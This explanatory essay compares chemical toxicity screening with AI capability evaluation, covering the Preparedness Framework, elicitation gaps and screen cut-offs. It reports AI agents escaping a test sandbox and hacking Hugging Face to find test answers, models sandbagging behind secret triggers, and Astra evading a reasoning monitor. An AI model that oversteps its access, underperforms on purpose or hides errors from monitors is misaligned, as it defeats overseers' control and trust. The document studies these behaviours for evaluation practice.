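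This arrangement is weak because a chemical can harm a growing brain at doses that leave an adult looking healthy. In *Brominated Flame Retardants*, Eriksson, Jakobsson and Fredriksson (2001) gave ten-day-old mice a single dose of one of several flame retardants, including two PBDEs, a family of chemicals that manufacturers used in furniture foam. The mice didn't appear ill, but months later those given either PBDE moved abnormally, and this worsened with age. One of the two PBDEs also impaired learning and memory.

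The EPA had published a guideline for the brain-development study ten years earlier. By 2001, PBDEs were already in homes across the United States. Herbstman and colleagues (2010), in *Prenatal Exposure to PBDEs and Neurodevelopment*, measured them in umbilical cord blood from 210 births in New York and found that children with higher levels scored lower on tests of development. An observational study can't prove that the chemicals caused the lower scores, but the findings agree with the results in mice.

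An escalation rule can respond only to what the earlier tests measure. If those tests measure poisoning in adults, the rule will send few chemicals to a study of brain development, and the low number of referrals may look like evidence that harm to brain development is rare. The obvious remedy is to add a cheap first-tier test for that harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets international test guidelines, issued recommendations in 2023 on using a battery of cell tests for this purpose.

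### The wrong species or the wrong form

TGN1412 was an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by stimulating immune cells. Monkeys tolerated 500 times the dose its developers chose for the first human volunteers. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006) reports that all six men who received the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Within a day they were critically ill with failing organs, though all six survived.

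The developers had tested for toxicity in monkeys, which carry the molecule that the antibody binds to. But Eastwood and colleagues (2010) found in *Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412 Trial Failure Explained by Species Differences in CD28 Expression on CD4+ Effector Memory T-Cells* that the monkeys lack this molecule on one type of immune cell that carries it in humans. Tests on human cells had also looked reassuring, because of how the laboratory presented the drug. Stebbings and colleagues (2007) showed in *"Cytokine Storm" in the Phase I Trial of Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* that the antibody did little when dissolved in the liquid around the cells but provoked a strong reaction when fixed to a surface.

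For years, coho salmon returning to streams around Seattle died before they could spawn, often within hours of rain. Tian and colleagues (2021), in *A Ubiquitous Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical Induces Acute Mortality in Coho Salmon*, soaked particles of tyre rubber in water, separated the mixture into smaller and smaller fractions, and tested each on fish until they isolated the poison. It was 6PPD-quinone, a chemical nobody had made on purpose, which forms when a common tyre preservative, 6PPD, reacts with ozone in the air. In a revised measurement, the same group found that about 95 nanograms per litre kills half of young coho, which makes it one of the most poisonous substances known for any fish.

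To find this hazard, testers needed both the right form of the chemical and the right species. A thorough study of 6PPD itself could have missed it, and so could a test of the quinone on the usual laboratory fish. Hiki and colleagues (2021) found in *Acute Toxicity of a Tire Rubber-Derived Chemical, 6PPD Quinone, to Freshwater Fish and Crustacean Species* that the quinone did not kill zebrafish or medaka at the highest concentrations they could test.

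### When the tests work and the findings stay hidden

Tests found signs of harm from PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used in waterproof clothing and food packaging, although PFAS often appear in lists of screening failures. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on regulating AI, recounts that toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont linked low doses to enlarged livers in rats around 1961 and later found signs of a connection with birth defects and prostate cancer, but that the company suppressed the evidence. The tests had the right endpoint and used an informative species.

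Better screening would have done little about this, but duties to disclose, outside access to raw data and protection for whistleblowers might have helped. The difference between missing a hazard and concealing it matters for AI because developers run most of the tests on their own models. When a hazard surfaces late, an investigator should first establish whether the developer was unaware of it or didn't disclose it, since a new benchmark would only fix a lack of awareness.

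### Which hazards OpenAI tracks

The earlier account of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* took its three tracked categories as given. They are the output of a filter. OpenAI measures an ability at every covered release only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
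- **Severe:** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** Nobody could have caused the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

Diclofenac is a useful test of these criteria, though OpenAI didn't design them for veterinary drugs. By Frank and Sudarshan's estimate, the harm was easily severe enough. It was also new, and a laboratory could have measured the drug's effect on vultures. But nobody had described the causal path before the vulture population collapsed, so diclofenac would have failed the first criterion. It would probably have failed the last one too, since the harm built up over years and a ban was always feasible. India banned veterinary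 use in 2006, but by then most of the vultures were dead, and the population could recover only slowly because a pair raises at most one chick a year.

The last criterion excludes only those slow harms that someone could correct, and correcting them may prove very difficult once an industry depends on the product.

Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense for a screen, which can't detect a hazard without a test for it. But the requirement can also be circular, because developers have less reason to build tests for hazards they don't track. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, its *research categories*, for which it promises to improve the measurements and review progress periodically. The list includes sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

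These research categories are endpoints that OpenAI has thought of but doesn't routinely include in its first tier, though it sometimes tests for them. For example, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes sections on sandbagging and undermining safeguards, with outside evaluations by Apollo Research and UK AISI.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The incident involved two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, internal-only research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the research model was the main cause.

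OpenAI had rated Sol High for cybersecurity, one step below Critical. The system card, dated 9 July, reported that Sol could find vulnerabilities but had been unable in testing to carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. OpenAI disclosed the incident 12 days later.

The research model's rating is harder to establish. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High, but it didn't name the research model. On 1 September OpenAI called a later model, Astra, the first it had designated Critical, so the research model had not been rated Critical. These announcements leave open whether OpenAI had rated it High or had not yet rated it.

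Critics think the rating should have been Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes several who thought the incident met OpenAI's definition of Critical, and reports that OpenAI didn't directly answer whether it did. The rating mattered because the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

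A model meets the Critical definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noted that the flaws in this incident might not have been severe enough to meet the first criterion. The second doesn't depend on how severe each flaw is, and the critics have a good case that it was met, although OpenAI could still dispute whether the target was "hardened" or the strategy "novel".

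Whatever the right rating was, OpenAI's screen did cover cyber ability and had flagged Sol as High. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that several independent benchmarks and expert assessments had already led Epoch to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack if their safeguards were off.

The screens mostly lacked a test of whether a model would attack someone without being asked to. There had been hints that a model might. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. That finding came from coding tasks, where a model has little reason to break into anything. Epoch AI also describes an earlier case in which UK AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity challenge, and the model tried to get into the system running the evaluation.

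After the incident, OpenAI built a test for this behaviour. It took the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity evaluation and added *honeypots*, decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. Sol, run without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The 56% doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, since OpenAI chose conditions likely to provoke the behaviour. But as with the vultures, the test was easy once someone knew to run it. At that rate, a few dozen runs before the incident would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

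Astra's clean result warrants some caution. OpenAI had by then trained its models to respect security restrictions. That was the right response, but a developer that trains against a known failure should expect good scores on tests modelled on that failure, and the next unexpected behaviour may look quite different.

A deeper tier may also have gone untriggered. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and OpenAI must write a report showing that they are adequate. In February 2026, critics said the company had skipped this for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which that model had not demonstrated.

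The framework is ambiguous here because OpenAI uses the phrase when describing the risk but doesn't include that condition in its list of required safeguards. If OpenAI's reading is right, the requirement depended on an ability in the research categories, which OpenAI may not yet be able to measure rigorously. The brain-development study is similar, since this costly precaution is triggered by a signal that the routine tests don't reliably produce.

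The screens had also been designed with too little attention to where harm might occur. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered riskiest. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring didn't cover every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing as a step in internal deployment.

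Finally, the card's reassuring result was for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a stronger model drove the incident. The tested form differed from the hazardous one, as with 6PPD and its quinone. Weak elicitation creates a similar mismatch.

### Harm that builds up slowly

The Hugging Face incident was sudden and OpenAI noticed it within weeks. Some people worry more about harms that no single incident would reveal. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that AI policy has concentrated on acute risks, much as chemical regulation concentrated on acute poisoning until the late 1960s. Its main example is hiring. Someone can observe software openly rejecting a candidate for a bad reason, but if the software consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower, no individual can tell that it happened to them, even though the total effect may be just as serious.

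Developers could measure this harm quite easily. Suppose that a system gives one group of applicants a 9% chance of an interview and an equally qualified group a 10% chance. A tester would need about 13,500 applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far too many for a human panel but routine for an automated benchmark. If a million people from the disadvantaged group applied through the system, they would lose about 10,000 interviews. So this harm can meet OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable, but the size and speed of the damage rule it out.

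Other slow harms are much harder to test for. To find out whether years of talking to an AI companion make teenagers lonelier, researchers would need to follow them for years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times. A screen before release can check for warning signs, such as a model that discourages users from seeing friends, but it can't measure the outcome. Population studies are better suited to measuring it. Field studies of vultures and bees similarly found harms that the laboratory tests had missed.

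According to its framework, OpenAI set a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser or slower harms through other safety work. The GPT-5.6 card reports tests of bias and of how the models respond to users in simulated mental health conversations. But these harms have no capability threshold in the framework, so a bad score doesn't lead to a deep dive the way a high biology score can.

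The essay also objects to who makes these choices. Citing the risk communication expert Peter Sandman, it warns that experts lose public trust when they dismiss hazards that people see in their own lives. Choosing endpoints is partly a decision about which harms are acceptable, and a developer that presents the choice as purely technical is making that decision for everyone else. Developers therefore have good reason to publish their endpoints, along with the hazards they considered and left out. This alone doesn't justify testing for everything that worries people, and the essay concedes that poorly founded outrage can draw resources away from well-documented harms.

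### Narrow and strong, or broad and weak

Developers can reasonably reply that, with a limited budget, it is better to screen well for a few catastrophic risks than badly for many lesser ones.

False alarms support the reply. Suppose each endpoint has its own test with a specificity of 90%, and the tests' errors are independent. With 3 endpoints, 27% of safe models will fail at least one test. With 12, 72% will, so most safe models would still go on to confirmatory studies. To get back to 27%, the developer would have to raise every test's specificity to about 97%. Unless the tests improve, that means higher cut-offs and more missed dangers, including in biology and cybersecurity.

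A simple comparison of missed harm also supports the reply. Suppose there are ten dangerous models, six of them dangerous because of abilities that the developer tracks and four for other reasons. A narrow screen catches 95% of the six and none of the four, or 5.7 models on average. A broad screen, with the same budget spread over more hazards, catches 70% of all ten, or 7. The broad screen is better if every model would do equal harm, but the narrow one prevents more harm if a model in the tracked group would do more than about 1.9 times as much damage as one of the others. Most people would say that a pandemic does far more than 1.9 times as much damage as biased hiring software.

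A developer can make this calculation only if it knows how bad the untracked harms are. It may have a fair idea for hiring bias, but it has none for hazards that nobody has thought of. Nobody would have ranked the effect of a cattle painkiller on vultures among the gravest risks to human life in India, for example. The reply is therefore a good argument for leaving out hazards that a developer has examined and found to be smaller, but not for failing to look for new ones.

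A developer can let a few well-tested endpoints trigger a deep study and use many others only as a watch list, where a high score means that someone reads the transcripts. A watch list takes far less expert time, so it can be much longer. Google's Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less severe harms, are a step in this direction. The EU's Code of Practice goes further on paper. It requires every signatory to assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and to search for others, including risks to public health and to society as a whole.

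A test with a very general endpoint is probably the best tool for finding hazards that nobody can name in advance. Tian and colleagues found 6PPD-quinone without knowing what they were looking for, because they kept checking whether the fish died. The closest equivalent for AI is to watch what models do during long, difficult tasks and flag anything they had no permission to do. OpenAI's expanded monitoring works roughly like this, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards, whatever the task. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. This is a lot for a screen that will usually find nothing, but the same monitoring on the July evaluation might well have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

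## Getting a model to show its full ability in the screen

A screen that looks for the right hazard can still clear a dangerous model if the testers don't get the model to do its best. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test recorded and what the model could have done. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it includes an account of how testers elicited the ability. It cites a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI agents, that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some tasks.

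Weak elicitation nearly always lowers scores, so repeating the same screen doesn't correct the error. The resulting false negatives do more damage in the first tier than in later ones, because a model that the screen clears never reaches the deep study. If a screen catches 80% of dangerous models and the deep study catches 95% of those it receives, the programme catches 76% overall, and even a perfect deep study could only raise that to 80%. Deep studies can also suffer from weak elicitation, but experts who spend weeks with a model have some chance of noticing that it can do more than its scores suggest.

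### Refusals counted as inability

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and an automated grader will usually mark a refusal as a wrong answer, so the score partly measures the model's willingness to answer. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released version scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and improved its biology skills, and the copy beat the human experts' baseline on the same questions.

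OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the scoring of refusals determined whether the model fell above or below the threshold. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI's indicative threshold is 80%. Astra scored 63%, which is a pass because it is below the threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive partial answers as correct, the score was 90%. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. The published percentages correspond to about 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers, so SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

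Refusals are the easiest cause of a low score to spot because they appear in the transcripts. Counting them as successes takes almost no effort, but it works less well as models become more cautious, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI says that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and that this mostly explains the large jumps in its scores.

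A better remedy is to test a *helpful-only* variant, a copy of the model the developer has trained to comply with every request. Wallace and colleagues found that a modest amount of extra training brought gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. The developer has to guard the variant closely, because anyone who stole it would have a model with no safeguards. Outside testers usually can't make a helpful-only variant of a closed model, so they depend on the developer to supply one, as OpenAI did for SecureBio.

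Using a helpful-only version of a model doesn't always change the result. OpenAI ran helpful-only versions of Astra on three new tests of biological design, and they scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on two and slightly lower on the third. Neither the helpful-only versions nor the ordinary model reached the threshold on any of the tests.

### Poor prompts and missing tools

A model may also fail because nobody gave it clear instructions, a web browser or a way to run code. The failed runs often contain badly formed commands or repeat the same useless step many times. Fixing the problem mostly takes staff time, because someone has to read the failures and repair the set-up. Large developers make such mistakes too. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the test.

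An attacker can improve a set-up very cheaply. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an open model's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting point, within a limit of eight hours on one high-end AI chip and without help from a stronger model or a human expert. Renting the chip for that long costs perhaps a few tens of dollars. A 40% relative gain would take a model from 50% to 70%. The puzzles came from a high-school competition and the model is weak by current standards, so the gain may not carry over to newer systems. But a screen that puts less effort than this into the set-up measures less ability than a hobbyist could get from the model.

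Some additions don't improve a model's scores. Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss answer each question and vote, which didn't help on the two biology tests where they tried it.

### Too little computing time

Most tests of AI agents limit how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model can process. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the best models tested, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

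The effect is this large because longer tasks need more tokens, so a token limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. UK AISI has a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A screen that stopped at 10 million tokens and counted only completed attacks would have given every model a score of zero.

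McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more broadly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task, and compared scores at the compute limits testers usually set with scores at much higher limits.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
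| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little, partly because testers already run them with generous limits. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed UK AISI's results on 71 hacking puzzles, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* similarly found no plateau for seven models on two simulated attacks.

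Newer models make better use of a large token budget than older ones. A screen that keeps the same token limit from year to year will therefore become less sensitive. UK AISI found that progress in hacking ability over the past year looked about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

To check whether a token limit is too low, testers can plot the score against the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) to get the gain per tenfold increase. They treat a result below one percentage point as levelling off. If a model scores 38% at 25 million tokens and 41% at 50 million, it is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the tester has stopped too early.

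A model that often runs out of tokens won't necessarily do better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but hardly improved when the testers doubled the limit. Extra budget can also help with one endpoint and not another. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget raised success at attacking systems in Cybench but didn't meaningfully improve success at investigating attacks. In the investigations, the agent often made the extra searches after it had missed the crucial clue.

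Large token budgets are affordable for a screen. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most. Five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would therefore cost about $3,600 per model, far less than any uplift trial. But each doubling of the budget adds only about the same number of percentage points to a model's score. In UK AISI's illustration, a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would require a budget of 100 million tokens.

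### Too few attempts

Published scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Wei and colleagues list the number of attempts per task in earlier hacking evaluations, which ranged from 3 in the original Cybench paper to 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 12 for OpenAI's o3. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt will solve it at least once 14% of the time in 3 attempts, 46% of the time in 12, and 79% of the time in 30. A cut-off score is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also fix the number of attempts.

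The right number of attempts depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can try thousands of times and will know when they have succeeded, while someone attacking a live network may set off an alarm on the first try.

Feedback matters for the same reason. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 9 points when the models got no feedback and by 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. A hacker finds out almost at once whether an attempt worked, but a person trying to grow a virus may wait days or weeks. A biology screen that counts a question as solved if any of dozens of answers is correct will therefore exaggerate the danger, unless the user could tell which answer was correct.

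### No further training

Ordinary test results don't show how much further training would improve a model. The only way to find out is to train it, which is usually the most expensive kind of elicitation.

For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model on biology and hacking tasks with OpenAI's own best methods. The training raised one score from zero to above the experts', but the model still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the main biology tests, and OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained versions didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

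*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) separates training that brings out an ability the model already has from training that teaches it a new one. Bringing out an existing ability may need very little data or computing power, so attackers with few resources might manage it, while teaching a new one generally takes more. A developer releasing a model's weights has to worry about both. If the model stays on the developer's servers and users can't fine-tune it, a score that depends on heavy teaching overstates what those users could do, though the score still matters if someone steals the weights.

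Further training makes sense in the screen for every open-weight release and any model that customers can fine-tune. For other models, a developer could do it occasionally to measure how much it changes the results.

### Sandbagging

A model may also score badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could catch this. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, though two had distracting quirks such as switching languages in the middle of an answer.

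In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger called Oak. It wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger. As a test for sandbagging, the team's investigation had a sensitivity of one in two and a specificity of zero in three.

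In the second phase the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer from the relevant test, and Cedar's scores jumped. The team then identified Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, but it changed its mind about Oak, so it still got only two out of five right. It ran out of time to try the method on the hacking test where Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on that test by 35 points.

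The method is less useful for proving that a model sandbagged, because it sometimes raised honest models' scores too, in one case by 10 points on a science test. Much of Oak's 35-point gain was probably not recovered ability, since its secret trigger accounted for only 13 points.

A screen doesn't need to establish whether a low score came from sandbagging or a poor set-up. In either case, testers can train the model on a correct example, record the higher score and compare it with the cut-off. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. This method requires correct examples from the same test, since training on two other tests did nothing to expose Oak. Open-ended research tasks may have no agreed correct answer to train on. Training the models to stop refusing didn't recover any of the hidden abilities.

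The remedy may not keep working. The experiment's main game had only two sandbaggers, both built from the same model, and the remedy might work less well on a model that sandbags without having been built to. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) also found that a few good examples were often enough to recover a hidden ability. But in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built test models whose hidden abilities are much harder to recover, which suggests that the earlier results overstate how well the remedies work.

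In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off a small share of a model's internal components. In four open models instructed to sandbag, this recovered part of the lost performance, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. The method requires access to the weights. It also chooses the components by comparing the same model when honest and when sandbagging, and a tester who only suspects sandbagging wouldn't know which state the model was in.

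### What OpenAI found with Astra

OpenAI told Astra to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. A second model checked Astra's written reasoning for sandbagging. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. It caught nearly all of the deliberate errors that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made under the same instructions. It caught none of Astra's on a set of coding tasks. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

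This is evidence of what Astra can do when told to, not evidence that it sandbags unprompted. When OpenAI told Astra only that its reasoning was under observation, Astra didn't hide its sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions. Still, testers who screen Astra or a similar model now have much less reason to be reassured when they find no sign of sandbagging in its reasoning. The hidden drop was 16 points, enough to put a model below any cut-off between 69% and 85%, and nothing suggests that 16 is the maximum.

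Testers can still check whether a score is lower than they would expect from the model's other results. In a test of predicting which proteins bind together, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra, a generally stronger model, scored zero. Astra's helpful-only version also scored zero, so refusals are an unlikely explanation. OpenAI has retired this test, partly because a variable's name revealed the number of correct answers, but that flaw would have made the test easier, so it doesn't explain the zero.

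An unexpectedly low score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a model is deliberately underperforming. One of the honest models that Taylor's blue team accused of this was a small model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing, which made it look like a large model performing suspiciously badly. Scores on related tests are probably a better guide than size to what a model should achieve.

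### How hard to push

Testers could keep improving their set-up forever, so they need a stopping point. The natural one is the effort they expect from the attackers they are worried about. Wei's eight hours of chip time and Wallace's multi-million-dollar budget are both reasonable, but for different attackers. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. This helps predict which attacks criminals would find profitable, but a government preparing for war may not care about the price.

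Evaluators also need to revise the assumed budget regularly. As UK AISI points out, the price per token is falling, so a criminal gang may soon be able to afford an attack that only a government can afford this year.

### Clearing a model on a lower bound

OpenAI describes Astra's test results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", and its *Preparedness Framework* takes the same view of any one-time elicitation. This is accurate, since a model that solved 60% of the tasks can solve at least 60%. A lower bound is all a developer needs to flag a model. But to clear one, the developer has to believe that nobody else will get a score above the cut-off, and that requires an upper bound, which the test hasn't provided.

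OpenAI's decision not to treat Astra as Critical in biology shows how hard it is to tell whether a screen has captured a model's full ability. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four of the current tests. It came closest on a test about viral packaging, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The shortfall is reassuring only if a determined team couldn't close the gap, which can't be determined from the score alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.529 is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a generation of general progress made no difference on this test.

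No test can establish the most anyone will ever achieve with a model, but a developer can estimate how much capability likely attackers might add before the next test and leave a safety margin of that size.

Suppose a screen has 100 hacking tasks and a cut-off of 50. A new model solves 41 with the ordinary set-up, so it passes without a deep study. The developer knows from work on earlier models that better tools, more attempts and a larger token budget add 12 points on average. With those, the model would solve about 53 and go on to a deep study.

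The developer could give every model the full treatment, or keep the cheap set-up and flag any model that solves 38 or more tasks. The second option relies on every model gaining exactly 12 points from the full treatment. If the gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6, half the models will gain more than 12. A model that solves 35 tasks in the cheap set-up and gains 18 would reach 53 without being flagged. To cover 95% of models, the developer would need a margin of about 22 points, and so would have to flag every model that solves 28 or more.

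That would send many safe models to a deep study. It would be better to rerun only the models that score between 28 and 49, using full effort, and escalate those that then reach 50. This adds a small tier inside the screen and costs perhaps a few thousand dollars per rerun. The developer should remeasure the gain for each generation, because newer models tend to benefit more from extra effort.

The margin also has to cover improvements that people make after the test. If new tools and techniques let a model solve one more task each month, a model that solves 44 tasks with full effort will reach the cut-off in six months. The developer can put that date on the result and retest before then. Anthropic's old rule, which required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements, was similar but gave every model the same interval. A model that solved 30 tasks could safely wait longer,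 and one that solved 48 should have a new test within two months.

An expiry date does little for an open-weight model because the developer can't withdraw the model when the date arrives, so the margin has to cover the model's whole useful life. At one point a month, two years of use would require a margin of 24 points. On this screen, the developer should therefore release the weights only if the model solves fewer than 26 tasks with full effort, including further training.

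## Setting the cut-off of the screen

The cut-off of 50 tasks in the hacking example was arbitrary. A lower cut-off would catch more dangerous models but send more safe ones to a deep study, so the right level depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. It also depends on how accurate the deep study is, because the programme catches a dangerous model only if both tests detect it.

### Two tests in a row

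The sensitivities of the two tests multiply. If the screen detects 80% of dangerous models and the deep study detects 90% of those it receives, the net sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, lower than that of either test alone.

In return, the sequence produces few false alarms. If the screen wrongly flags 10% of safe models and the deep study wrongly confirms 5% of those, only 0.5% of safe models end up with safeguards they don't need.

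The 0.72 figure is exact if testers measured the 90% on models that the screen had already flagged. If they measured it on dangerous models in general, the figure holds only if the two tests' errors are independent, and they often won't be. A model that refuses questions or sandbags in the screen may do the same in the deep study, and the same team may have given it the same poor tools both times.

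Net sensitivity is higher when the screen and the deep study miss the same models. Suppose that, out of 100 dangerous models, the screen misses 20 and the deep study would miss 10. If those 10 are all among the 20 that the screen misses, the deep study detects every dangerous model that reaches it, and the programme catches 80. If the screen caught all 10, the deep study misses them and the programme catches 70. For two tests with these sensitivities, the net sensitivity always lies between 0.70 and 0.80.

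When the screen and the deep study miss the same models, an audit finds fewer of the screen's failures. If a developer audited the cleared models with deep studies, it would find 18 of the 20 missed models if the two tests' errors were independent, but only 10 if the tests shared as many misses as possible.

Sandbagging can lower the true detection rate further. If one dangerous model in ten sandbags well enough to pass both tests, the programme catches 72% of the rest, or about 65% of all dangerous models.

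When the screen and the deep study raise false alarms about the same models, more safe models get needless safeguards. If the screen flags every safe model that the deep study would wrongly confirm as unsafe, 5% of safe models get needless safeguards, ten times as many as if the two tests' errors were independent. A deep study is therefore more useful if it differs from the screen in its methods, its staff and the way it elicits the model's abilities.

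### A cohort of 200 model versions

Suppose a developer has 200 model versions to check, 4 of them dangerous. The deep study has a sensitivity of 0.90, and errors are independent. The developer can set the screen's cut-off high or low, or skip the screen and run the deep study on every version.

| Policy | Screen sensitivity | Screen specificity | Deep studies | Dangerous versions caught | Dangerous versions missed |
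|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cut-off | 0.80 | 0.90 | 22.8 | 2.88 | 1.12 |
| Low cut-off | 0.95 | 0.70 | 62.6 | 3.42 | 0.58 |
| Study everything | – | – | 200 | 3.60 | 0.40 |

With the high cut-off, the screen flags on average 3.2 dangerous versions and 19.6 safe ones, so the developer runs about 23 deep studies and misses 1.1 dangerous versions. With the low cut-off, the developer runs about 63 studies and misses 0.6. The low cut-off therefore requires 40 more studies to detect 0.54 more dangerous versions, or about 74 extra studies per extra detection.

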